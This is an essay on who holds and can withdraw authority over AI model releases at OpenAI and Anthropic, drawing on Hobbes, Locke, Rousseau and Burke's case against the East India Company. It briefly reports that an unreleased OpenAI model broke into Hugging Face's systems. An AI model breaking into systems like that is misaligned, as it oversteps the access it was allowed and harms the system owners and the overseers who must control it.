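# When authority over AI deployment can be withdrawn for failing the public good

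## Who decides whether an AI model is released, and whose power they use

AI companies largely decide for themselves when to release their models, which are trained systems such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A deployment decision is a decision to release a model, use it inside the company, restrict it or withdraw it. Safety teams, executives, board committees and boards of directors take part in these decisions, and nearly all of them act on delegated authority, which is power that someone else has given them for a purpose and within limits.

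The principal is the party that delegates authority, and the holder is the person or body that exercises it. The same body is often both. For example, a board of directors gets its power from the company's owners and delegates part of it to a chief executive, who delegates a smaller part to a safety team. Company directors are also the standard example of holders who are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to use their power loyally and carefully, for another's benefit or for a stated purpose.

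OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the interests of stockholders. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity," according to its charter, as quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

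Making money and serving the public can conflict over a single release, because delaying it loses money. Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If the people who make deployment decisions start to favour profit, someone may want to withdraw their authority, which starts with establishing who gave it to them.

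### The safety team and the executives

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that is very good at finding security holes in software. The company's evaluators test it first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, divides cyber risk into three tiers. The top tier covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. The framework's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

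The findings then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews the written reports, judges how much risk remains after safeguards, and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, so the group can advise against deploying our imagined model but can't block it.

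That procedure may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The company had found that its upcoming Astra system might have reached a critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The same month, news came that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and had given its duties to other groups. The source is OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, it's a good example of authority held at will, which a principal can withdraw for any reason, whereas authority held for cause can be withdrawn only on stated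 grounds. The summary doesn't suggest that the team lost its role over an inconvenient finding, but a team that holds its authority at will would have no protection if it did.

On paper, Anthropic gives a safety official decision-making power over deployment. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on July 8, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Every three to six months, internal experts draft a Risk Report on Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what deployment plans may follow from it. The officer is also responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions.

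The officer can probably stop a release, as long as the chief executive doesn't object too strongly. The policy's sections on procedure and governance have no rule for a disagreement between the two. The officer is an employee, and in a corporation, as Anthropic has explained when describing its own structure, the board picks and oversees the chief executive, and the leadership team hires and manages the employees.

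### The boards, and whoever stands above them

OpenAI has two main boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the public benefit corporation beneath it, which runs the business. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the committee an effective approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee is the first body above OpenAI's executives with an express power to block our imagined model.

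The committee's power comes from a written consent that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024. The board can presumably change that power, but it must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change. The board also appoints every director of the company below it and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission. For European purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland also oversees systemic risk under the OpenAI framework.

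The nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". The memorandum has no clause on who appoints the directors. Lower in the chain, one body hires and fires another, but the nonprofit's board claims to act for people who had no part in choosing it.

Anthropic's board ordinarily learns of a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. So does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects members of its board. If Anthropic starts using a model covered by the policy internally between two reports, it reviews that decision afterward, in the next report.

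There is one exception. Sometimes a developer argues that its model is acceptable because other companies' models already impose much of the same risk, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. When such an argument "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of an earlier version, describes the condition more broadly, saying approval is necessary if the decision rests "partly" on marginal risk. The difference matters because most decisions in a competitive industry rest partly on what competitors are doing. Whether the role was major is a question of interpretation, and the policy assigns such questions to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people whose decision would need approval.

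Version 3.2 of the policy, in April, gave the trust new powers to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). But the board can amend the policy if the chief executive and the officer propose it, and it only has to consult the trust. The trust's right to approve certain reports is therefore weaker than its rights as a shareholder.

The trust has considerable shareholder rights. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and the trust's single Class T share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust can also remove those directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit pointed out. For that, it would have to rely on a vote by the directors.

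Through an entity called Founder LLC, the company's seven co-founders control one Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is enough to elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, are both co-founders. Daniela chairs the board and, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, sits on its nominating and corporate governance committee, which an exemption for controlled companies allows. The chief executive therefore helps choose some of the people who oversee him, though not the majority.

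### The state that grants the charter

A corporation exists because a state granted it a charter. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that state is Delaware, and its law defines what their directors owe and to whom. Two states have also used their powers over charities to shape who controls OpenAI's releases.

The restructuring agreements are commitments OpenAI made in October 2025 to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who agreed in return not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. They came about because OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, as the Delaware Department of Justice recounted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and because both officials have a legal role in protecting charities and the people they serve. Under the agreements, the nonprofit keeps control of the company's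 board, the Safety and Security Committee keeps its power to halt releases, and the states get advance notice of major governance changes.

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, and OpenAI's stated beneficiary is "all of humanity". Neither Delaware nor California took the power to approve models. The California memorandum provides for regular meetings, information and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as a change in who controls the company. It has no clause that lets the attorney general stop a release, and whether the state could force OpenAI to keep its promises is a separate question. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so a state cannot influence its board through one.

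The two chains look like this:

| | Who advises | Who decides | Who can halt a release | Who can remove the decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 procedure, under revision since August 2026) | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | The company's board can replace executives; the nonprofit's board can replace that board |
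| Anthropic (policy of July 2026) | Internal experts, sometimes outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its authority over the chief executive; the board or the trust, by refusing approval where marginal risk plays a major role | The board can replace the chief executive; the trust can replace four of seven directors |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have a more familiar arrangement, in which founders hold a large share of the votes. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the voting power. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, as noted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). No charity or independent trust can replace those boards. Zuckerberg and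 Musk are also the chief executives of their companies, so each has the most say over whether he keeps the job. A safety team at either company may do careful work and get a serious hearing, but if it disputes the chief executive's decision, it has no one to appeal to except him.

### Five things a principal can do

Suppose that on Monday a company's executives release the model discussed earlier, which finds security holes. By Thursday criminals have used it to break into hospital networks, and it turns out that the executives had seen test results pointing to exactly this outcome. The board, which gave the executives their authority, now has several choices.

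The board can override the executives by ordering a model offline. Strictly speaking, this does not withdraw their authority, because it reverses only one decision. The executives may still release the next model the following Monday.

The board can narrow the executives' authority, for example by letting them keep releasing ordinary models but requiring a board vote for any model in the top cyber tier.

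The board can suspend the executives' authority over deployment. It then makes all deployment decisions itself for ninety days while an investigator works out who knew what. After that, the authority returns to the executives unless the board votes to keep it.

The board can dismiss the chief executive and appoint another, who will have the same power over releases. This is the right remedy if the trouble was a reckless individual, but it does very little if anyone in that job would face the same pressure to release models.

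The board can also permanently revoke the executives' power to release models, and either give it to a different body or keep it.

Halting a release overrides one decision without withdrawing anyone's authority, so the same people will decide about the next model on the same terms. Overriding a decision and withdrawing authority are easy to confuse, and a company has some reason to encourage the confusion, because a halted release makes for a reassuring announcement. OpenAI's committee can override a decision by halting a release, while the Anthropic trust's main power is to remove people. OpenAI's nonprofit board can also remove people. Since it created the committee's authority, it can presumably narrow that authority too, which would weaken the check and leave the executives freer than before.

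Unlike the other responses, suspension has no clause in either the California memorandum or the governance section of Anthropic's policy. Yet it best fits the first week after an incident, when the harm is clear but people don't yet know who is to blame. A board could improvise a suspension under its general powers, but it would be doing so during a crisis, with the executives present.

### The order of work

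Withdrawing authority because its holders failed the public good takes more than a vote. Someone must first establish that the authority was delegated, since only a principal, or someone with a right to act for one, can take it back. There must also be a public-good standard, a written test other than profit that deployment decisions must meet. Without it, people can define "failing the public good" however they like. The principal then chooses triggers, the events or findings that permit or require withdrawal, preferably before a particular model is at stake. Someone must gather evidence that a trigger has occurred, and most of that evidence is inside the company under suspicion. Only then can the principal act, by whichever means fits the failure. It should have settled beforehand who takes over, because the model will still be running and someone will have to decide what to do with it.

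## Establishing whether the public ever delegated the power

Inside a company, it's usually easy to find out who delegated power to whom, because a board resolution, contract or share certificate records it. There are far fewer such documents above the level of the board. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic both claim to work for humanity's benefit, but the public never signed anything. If the public never delegated power to them, it can't take that power back the way a board takes it back from a chief executive.

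Political philosophers have faced this problem before, since no population ever signed a document appointing its king. Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau all explained political power as something that people had handed over, but they disagreed about whether people could take it back.

### Hobbes and the ruler who promised nothing

In chapter 18 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes imagines a crowd without a government. Each person agrees with every other to obey one man or one assembly, the sovereign, and to treat whatever the sovereign does as their own act. The sovereign is not a party to this agreement and promises nothing.

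Hobbes thought that a sovereign couldn't make a binding promise to his subjects. He couldn't make it to the people as a body, because they aren't yet a body when they choose him. If he made it to each of them separately, it would lapse once he took power, since any act a subject complained about would count as the subject's own. Nobody could enforce the promise either. If one subject alleged a breach and another denied it, there would be no judge above the sovereign to decide, so they would have to settle it by fighting, which is what they appointed him to prevent.

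So the members of the crowd are the principals, but they have given the power away and can't reclaim it for misconduct. Their duty to obey does end when the sovereign can no longer protect them. Hobbes explains in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, that nobody can sign away the right to defend himself when no one else can do it for him. He describes no procedure for deciding that protection has failed, so presumably subjects judge this for themselves. Where the power goes depends on how the sovereign lost it. If a monarch submits to a conqueror, his subjects become the conqueror's subjects. If he gives up the throne for himself and his heirs, they are left with no government.

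In Hobbes's account, even a powerful AI company would be a subject rather than the sovereign. The sovereign makes the rules of property, and subjects are free to buy, sell and make contracts only where the sovereign has made no rule against it. On that view, an AI company can release models because no law forbids it, and the state could pass such a law without accusing the company of anything.

Hobbes's view of promises is more awkward for the AI companies. He wrote that covenants are "but words and breath" unless someone has the power to enforce them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is roughly this kind of promise, because the company wrote it and can amend it.

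### Locke and the broken trust

Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) treats government as a trust. In Locke's account, people who join a society authorise its legislature to make laws for the public good. The legislature holds "only a Fiduciary Power to act for certain ends" and forfeits it by plainly neglecting or opposing those ends. Because the community delegated the power, it returns to the community as a whole rather than to each person separately. The community may keep it, design a new form of government or put new people into the old one.

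Locke set a high bar for forfeiture. He thought people would put up with great mistakes and many bad laws, and would act only after "a long train of Abuses" had shown them what their rulers intended. Critics worried that his doctrine would cause constant rebellion. He answered that people are slow to abandon institutions they know, and that they will rebel against real misery whatever anyone tells them about the sanctity of kings. He also thought the doctrine would prevent rebellions by showing rulers the danger of breaking their trust.

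In one of Locke's examples, a ruler breaks his trust by using money and offices to win over the people's representatives, or by filling the assembly with candidates who have promised in advance how to vote. A chief executive who picked the members of an oversight committee for their willingness to approve releases would be doing something similar, even if every release turned out well.

Locke says the people decide whether a breach has happened, because anyone who appoints a deputy must be able to judge whether the deputy has done the job. That's persuasive for one man and his agent, but harder to apply to a nation, which may have no agreed way of delivering its verdict. Locke more or less admitted this when he said that if a ruler won't accept the people's judgment, they can only "appeal to Heaven", which in practice means fighting. Hobbes's complaint about the missing judge therefore still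 stands, and anyone designing a way to withdraw power from an AI company should probably worry about it at least as much as about how to define a breach.

A long train of abuses also takes time to accumulate, and some AI releases are permanent. In an article on Anthropic's Mythos model, Just Security points out that nobody can withdraw a model once a company publishes its weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Locke did account for this kind of harm, arguing that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as escape it, and that telling them to wait until they are in chains is "rather Mockery than Relief".

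Locke also contrasted two men who are after someone's money. A robber with a sword demands a purse that may hold less than 12 pence, and the owner may kill him. Another man refuses to return £100 that he was looking after, and the owner may not even hurt him. The difference is that a court can restore £100 but not a life. Locke was writing about the use of force, so applying this to AI releases is a stretch, but it seems a fair one. A principal has much less reason to be patient when a model's weights are about to become public than when it can still take the model offline.

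### Rousseau and the officials who serve at pleasure

In *Government in General*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau separates the sovereign from the government. The principal is the sovereign, the people acting together to make laws, and the government only carries those laws out. Its members hold "a commission, an employment", and the sovereign can "limit, modify or recover" their power at pleasure. The underlying claim is the title of another chapter, *That the Institution of Government Is Not a Contract*. Because officials have no contract with the people, they can't accuse the people of breaking one.

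This is authority held at will. Rousseau thought a people should leave an established government alone until it becomes incompatible with the public good. But in *How to Check the Usurpations of Government*, he called this caution "a maxim of policy and not a rule of right", so an official can't cite it in his own defence. Similarly, a board that employs a chief executive at will has the right to fire him on a whim, even though doing so may be stupid.

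The assembled people are the judge, and Rousseau wanted them to follow strict formalities so that nobody could mistake a faction for the whole people. He also saw that rulers could exploit these formalities by banning meetings in the name of public order and then treating the people's silence as consent. The decemvirs, Roman magistrates who held power for one year and then a second, tried to keep it by forbidding the assemblies to meet.

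Rousseau proposed regular assemblies that meet without being summoned and vote separately on whether to keep the form of government and whether to leave it in the hands of those now in charge. Separate votes let the people replace bad officials without redesigning the office, or abolish an office without blaming whoever holds it. Because sovereignty never left the people, they can give the job to someone else. An AI company's board could ask the same two questions every year about the executives who release its models.

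### The objection that the public delegated nothing

Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau all assume that the power began with the people. An AI company can reply that its power came from private transactions. Investors put up the money, the company bought chips and hired researchers under ordinary contracts, and the researchers built a model that customers chose to pay for. On this view, the public never had a power to release advanced AI models, so it couldn't have delegated one. A government that restricts releases is therefore regulating a business, as it does with drugs or aircraft, rather than taking back delegated power.

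Locke offers the company some support. He thought that people form governments to protect their property, and that a legislature breaches its trust when it invades that property.

The political side of the objection is harder to dismiss. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article published by the California Law Review. Anthropic refused and held to two limits, one of them on fully autonomous weapons. If the public had delegated AI companies their power and could withdraw it, the government could have claimed to speak for the public and ordered Anthropic to comply. Anyone who thinks a company should be free to refuse such an order must also think it should have some power that the state hasn't delegated to it.

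Whether a government's action is called a "recall" or "regulation" has practical effects. A principal can take back delegated power on the terms of the delegation. A regulator needs a law authorising it to act, and the company can challenge it in court. In the United States, the government must also compensate owners when it takes private property. A government that called its regulation a "recall" might hope to avoid these constraints, so even people who want much tighter control of AI companies have a reason to get the label right.

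### What the state and the donors gave

One reply to the objection is that a corporation isn't a purely private creation. The state recognises it as a legal person, separate from its owners, and normally limits the owners' losses to what they invested. Investors could get some of this protection by contract, for instance by persuading a bank that lends to the business to agree never to pursue them personally. But they couldn't get the same promise from every stranger the business might injure.

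Suppose criminals use a company's released model to shut down hospitals, and a court holds the company liable for more than it owns. Some patients will get no compensation, because the law protects the shareholders' other assets. The state gave the shareholders that protection partly at the patients' expense, and it can reasonably attach conditions to it.

A corporate charter still gives a company much less than power over AI releases. Almost anyone can form a corporation by filing the right forms, and a programmer can publish a model without one. The East India Company, which Edmund Burke accused of forfeiting its power, governed territory under its charter, and Delaware has given OpenAI and Anthropic no comparable power. If Delaware revoked a company's charter, the company would lose its corporate form, but the model and the skills of the people who built it would remain.

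A company's statement of its public purpose doesn't show that the public delegated power to it, because the company writes the statement itself. The founders of a public benefit corporation choose the benefit and write it into the charter. Anthropic likewise wrote the "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that this document doesn't constrain the company and doesn't cover the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the Department of Defense. Even if that criticism is unfair, the constitution is not evidence of delegation by the public.

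The argument works better for charities. OpenAI's nonprofit holds its assets, including its control of the business, for a charitable purpose, and its directors can't treat them as their own. That is why two attorneys general could negotiate over the restructuring. But founders and donors, not the public, set up the charity.

In Locke's political trust, the people who create the trust also benefit from it, so those harmed by a breach can take the power back. A charity separates the two roles. Humanity is the beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit, but it entrusted nothing to the nonprofit, except perhaps some forgone tax. Humanity has a claim to loyal treatment, which an attorney general can press, but it cannot dismiss the directors itself.

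### Power that nobody authorised

One can also ask what could justify the power, wherever it came from. Just Security warns in its article on Mythos that the next such model may come from a company whose leaders see the same capabilities and decide on a broad, rapid release. The public would then depend on the judgment of people it didn't choose.

In *Lecture I*, an essay based on a talk at Stanford, Seth Lazar (2024) asks what a power is for, how its holder uses it, and who the holder is. Suppose A governs B, C and D well. If nothing stops A from changing his mind, the others are still at risk. Even if strict procedures prevent that, B, C and D can still ask why A is in charge. Lazar answers that only the community subject to the power can put A in charge, and that it must do so through democratic procedures.

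Lazar's example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its decisions on users' posts. He finds the board's decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but denies that it has authority to govern, because Facebook alone decided to give it that role. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the same weakness because Anthropic gave its members their role, although they may well be wiser about AI than the average voter and less interested in profit than the average stockholder.

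This assumes, as Locke did, that nobody by nature has more power or jurisdiction than anybody else, so anyone who claims more has to justify it. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) applies this to groups, arguing that if those who exercise power over people lack the authority to do so, the people are not collectively self-determining.

Lazar accepts that some decisions properly belong to one person, who may make them however she likes. A homeowner doesn't need a mandate from the neighbours to choose her curtains. The company could argue that its releases are decisions of this kind, and that its users agreed to the terms of service. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) responds to that appeal to consent by arguing that users have no authority to accept risks on behalf of others, such as the hospitals, which never agreed to the terms. The company has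 a good case if a model's risks fall only on willing users, but not if the model can break into other people's computer systems.

It's less clear that releasing a model counts as governing. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community, and he makes stricter demands on it than on other kinds of power. A company governs its users when it trains a model to refuse certain requests. Releasing a model that finds security holes looks more like opening a chemical plant beside a town. Residents will want safety rules, but they won't usually ask whether the plant's owner has a democratic mandate.

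Lazar could answer that the release gives attackers more power over hospitals, and that his demands are strictest for power that shapes relations between other people. He also objects that AI companies settle questions of safety unilaterally and without transparency, which nearly describes a release decision. Extending his argument this far seems reasonable, but it might then apply to the plant's owner too.

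Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, comes to a similar view from sociology. He considers a power legitimate when the people subject to it believe it is rightful. Social media companies gave far more people a way to publish but still provoked a crisis of trust, because the public asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. The companies responded with appeals and, in Facebook's case, a court-like panel. Abiri thinks such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify its power to make them. He wants binding public law, and ways for the people affected to contest and shape the rules.

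Abiri measures belief, so a popular company could pass his test without any mandate, and an elected legislature could fail it. His evidence is more useful as a forecast that good safety results may not prevent a backlash against a company if the public doesn't accept its right to decide.

Both writers agree with AI companies that the public never delegated power to the companies, but they regard this as the problem. The lack of delegation changes what the public has to prove. Anyone who claims that delegated power has been forfeited must show a breach. A company that never had authority over the people it endangers has none to forfeit, so the public can impose conditions before the company does anything wrong, without waiting for Locke's "long train of abuses."

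A legislature can also create a delegation where none exists. Suppose a law prohibited the release of the most dangerous models without a licence, and set out what each licence was for and when it would lapse. A licensed company would then hold authority that the public had given it and could take back.

### Which links are delegations

A link in the chain is a delegation in the strict sense if an identifiable principal had the power, gave it to the holder for a purpose or within limits, and kept a way of taking it back. On that test, the links sort as follows:

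| From | To | Delegation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's board | Its chief executive and, through the executive, the safety team | Strict | The board could make the decisions itself and can reassign them |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | The Safety and Security Committee and the directors of the company below | Strict | The board created the committee's power by written consent, and it appoints and removes the directors |
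| Anthropic's stockholders, including the trust | Anthropic's board | Strict | They elect the directors, and the trust can remove the ones it elects |
| The state | A corporation | Strict for the corporate form, analogy for releases | The charter creates the company, but nobody needs a charter to release a model |
| The public | OpenAI's nonprofit | Analogy | The public is the beneficiary and gave the nonprofit no power; the attorney general acts on its behalf |
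| The public | AI companies in general | Analogy | The companies' power comes from property and contract, and no public body authorised it |
| Voters | Legislators and the attorneys general of California and Delaware | Strict | Voters elect them for fixed terms and can replace them |

A principal that strictly delegated the power can rely on its own documents to withdraw it and doesn't need a theory of legitimacy, though being willing to use them may be the harder part. If the power was delegated only by analogy, "withdrawing authority" means passing a law or going to court on the beneficiaries' behalf. Either may be justified, but only by the danger to other people or the terms of a charity, because the company never broke an agreement with the public.

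## How Burke judged that the East India Company had forfeited its power

The East India Company was a London trading company that came to rule much of India. It held political power under a written grant from the state, which AI companies do not. In 1783 Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament who had spent years investigating the Company, set out the conditions under which it should lose that power. The House of Commons passed the bill he was defending, but the House of Lords rejected it, and the Company governed for almost 75 more years.

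### A trading charter that grew into a government

On December 31, 1600, Elizabeth I made a group of London merchants into a corporation and gave it a 15-year monopoly on English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope. Her other subjects could trade there only with its licence. *Charter of the East India Company* reproduces the grant's public purposes, which were the honour of the nation, the wealth of its people, and more shipping and lawful trade for the benefit of the commonwealth.

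The charter also let the Crown revoke it on two years' notice if the trade proved unprofitable to the realm, according to *The Constitution of the First English East India Company*. *Founding of the English East India Company and early settlements* describes the ground more broadly, as harm to the good of the state. Either way, the test covered England's interests but not those of the people the Company would trade with.

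The Company soon showed that such terms might have little effect. In 1693 the Commons asked the king to dissolve it on three years' warning, and around the same time the Company forfeited its charter by forgetting to pay a tax. Sir Josiah Child, who ran the Company, spent heavily on bribes and got a new charter.

Meanwhile the Company's powers grew. Under a charter of 1683 it could raise troops and make war and peace in Asia, although the Crown kept the right to step in. In 1765, after the Company won two decisive battles, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

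The Company's power in Bengal came from both Parliament and the Mughal emperor. Burke knew this, and he accused the Company of withholding the £260,000 a year it owed the emperor under his grant. The emperor arguably had the better claim to take back Bengal's revenues, but only Parliament had the means to do so.

### Bengal and the Regulating Act

A famine struck Bengal in 1770. Two years later the Company's directors declared a deficit and asked the prime minister, Lord North, for help. The government had a financial interest in the Company, which had agreed to pay the Exchequer £400,000 a year.

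According to Burke, the Company auctioned the estates of Bengal in 1772. Old landowning families had to bid against moneylenders and the servants of Company officials, or else accept a pension, which the Company later took away. The Indian agent of Warren Hastings, the Company's governor in Bengal, acquired land at the auction that yielded £140,000 a year in rent. Senior officials also set out to eliminate the merchants who acted as middlemen between the Company and local manufacturers. The Company then used taxes from Bengal to buy Bengal's goods and shipped the goods to Europe.

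Parliament responded with the Regulating Act of 1773, which put Bengal under a governor-general and a council of four and set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta. Hastings became the first governor-general. He had no power to act without his council, so in principle his colleagues could restrain him, and three of them tried. Two of the three died, and the third, Philip Francis, gave up and went home. By 1781, Burke said, the council nominally had two members but effectively had only one.

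Hastings then abolished the provincial councils that managed Bengal's revenue, although the directors had ordered him to change nothing without their consent. Council members had to record their reasons and disagreements, so a diligent reader in London could work out roughly what was going on. Hastings replaced the councils with a committee in Calcutta, under instructions that it was "not necessary that they should enter dissents". According to Burke, the directors then knew nothing about their own revenues.

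The Act had put a check on Hastings inside Bengal, but the check depended on a few people staying alive and in their posts. The Act also left any move against Hastings to the Company, since the king could remove a governor-general during his term only at the directors' request.

### Why a charter could be forfeited

In November 1783 Charles James Fox, then governing in coalition with his old enemy North, introduced a bill to replace the Company's directors with seven commissioners. According to the bill's title, as printed on Fox's *Substance of the speech of the Right Honourable Charles James Fox* (1783), the commissioners were to act "for the benefit of the proprietors, and of the public". The proprietors were the Company's shareholders.

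Opponents said the bill attacked "the chartered rights of men". In *Mr. Burke's speech, on the 1st December 1783*, Burke replied that they were confusing two kinds of charter. Magna Carta restrained power and destroyed monopoly, whereas the Company's charter created both. He nonetheless conceded that the Company's rights were perfectly valid and that it had bought them honestly, more than once. He granted its right to collect £7 million a year, command 60,000 soldiers and dispose of the lives of 30 million people.

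Burke argued that political power over people, and any privilege that excludes them, must ultimately benefit them. Such powers are therefore held in trust. Their holder is accountable for how they are used, and the trust can end altogether if the holder departs far enough from its purpose. This is close to Locke's view of government, but Burke could identify Parliament as the body the Company answered to, because Parliament had granted its power.

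Burke argued that when Parliament took the Company's money, it sold "our authority, not our control". It had no right to sell its duties, and the payment gave it one more reason to intervene. He added that Parliament also held its power in trust, so people should judge it by how it used the power it took back.

Burke's concession is useful in arguments about AI companies, where a safety committee or board may have a formally valid appointment. On his view, a valid appointment doesn't protect those who have betrayed the purpose of their power. The argument applies best where the delegation is strict, as it is between OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee.

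### The four conditions

Burke was reluctant to abolish an established government on the basis of a theory. He rejected the general complaint that merchants shouldn't rule, because he had known merchants with the abilities of great statesmen and statesmen with the character of pedlars. He would presumably also have rejected the general complaint that profit-making companies shouldn't decide on AI releases. Before he would alter the Company's charter, he wanted proof of four things, "as visible to me as the light of the sun".

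Burke's first condition was that the abuse affected something great and important. This rules out revoking a charter over matters that ordinary regulation could handle. His evidence was mostly the size of the Company's territories, which covered 281,412 square miles, more than any European state except Russia and Turkey, and held more than four times the population of Great Britain. He also described the people who lived there, comparing their princes to those of Germany, because he suspected that his colleagues found it hard to sympathise with Indians.

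The second condition was that the abuse itself be great. When one of Fox's opponents remarked that there were abuses in the Company's government, Burke answered that this proved nothing, because every government has abuses. He claimed that the Company had sold every Indian ruler it had dealt with, broken every treaty it had made, and ruined everyone who trusted it. In one of his examples, Hastings took £400,000 to help the ruler of Oudh invade the Rohillas, a neighbouring people with whom the Company had no quarrel.

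Burke offered to overlook the Company's crimes as a government if anyone could show that it had been a competent merchant, but it had not been. Its government in Bengal once set aside £50,000 to persuade seven members of its Board of Trade to promise, on their honour, not to take profits that their oaths already forbade.

Burke's claim about "every treaty" should make a reader suspicious. He had never been to India, he was arguing for his own party's bill, and when he later led the impeachment of Hastings, the House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795. But Burke drew on a large body of published evidence from two parliamentary committees, whose members had agreed on their findings despite their different politics. The acquittal also matters less than it might seem, because a company can be unfit to govern even if no individual in it is guilty of a crime.

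Burke's third condition was that the abuse be habitual rather than accidental. This protects a holder of power from losing it over one disaster or one rogue official. He hardly argued separately that the Company's abuse was habitual, because he thought the evidence he had already given made this obvious. Of his conditions, this one fits AI worst, for the same reason that Locke's "long train of abuses" fits it badly.

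The last condition was that the abuse be "utterly incurable in the body as it now stands constituted". If new people or better rules would solve the problem, a principal should try those and keep the institution. Burke gave this condition far more attention than the third, and his evidence for it is probably the most useful part of the speech for anyone judging a company today.

Burke began by pointing out that the directors had condemned the same acts as Parliament, in stronger language, and had gone on supporting the people responsible. Hastings kept his power through years of official censure. Officials who followed orders and exposed corruption lost their careers, and Francis, whom the directors had constantly praised, found their doors shut to him when he came home. Nandakumar (Burke's "Nundcomar"), an Indian official, accused Hastings of wrongdoing and was hanged for an unrelated offence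 before he had finished giving evidence. After that, Burke said, the complaints stopped. People in the Company learned how to behave by watching who prospered, and paid little attention to its resolutions.

Burke then explained the directors' behavior. The stock that qualified a man to be a director was worth about £2,500 and paid about £160 a year, but his son could go out to Bengal and sell a single contract for £40,000. People therefore bought the stock for its votes, which they used to protect officials in India who could make their families rich. Burke thought shareholders who cared only about their dividends would have been safer, because they would at least have stopped employees from robbing the Company. The usual worry about AI companies is almost the reverse, that shareholders care too much about profit.

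Burke ended with a recent test that the Company had failed. The Commons had resolved that the directors had a duty to recall Hastings and William Hornby, the governor of Bombay. The shareholders met and told the directors not to comply. To their credit, the directors still investigated from June to October and resolved to take steps to remove both men, though seven directors protested. The shareholders met again and, without looking at any documents, ordered the directors to reverse the decision.

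The directors couldn't dismiss Hastings themselves. They could ask the king to do it, but they lacked the support of the people who elected them. Similarly, whether an AI company's board can really dismiss a chief executive depends on who could overrule or replace the directors soon afterwards, and whose side those people would take.

Fox's opponents wanted to leave the government of India with the directors, exclude the shareholders from it, and add stricter rules. Burke compared this to appointing a wolf to guard the sheep and fitting it with a muzzle that opened only an inch or two. The shareholders would still elect the directors and would choose men like themselves.

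### The case against the bill

The Company's defenders had a good argument about property. The Company had paid for its rights, and its investors had bought stock on the understanding that the state would honour them. If a majority in Parliament could declare this charter broken, it might do the same to the charters of the Bank of England and the City of London. Burke replied that the Bank and the City should have "no security at all" if they behaved as the Company had.

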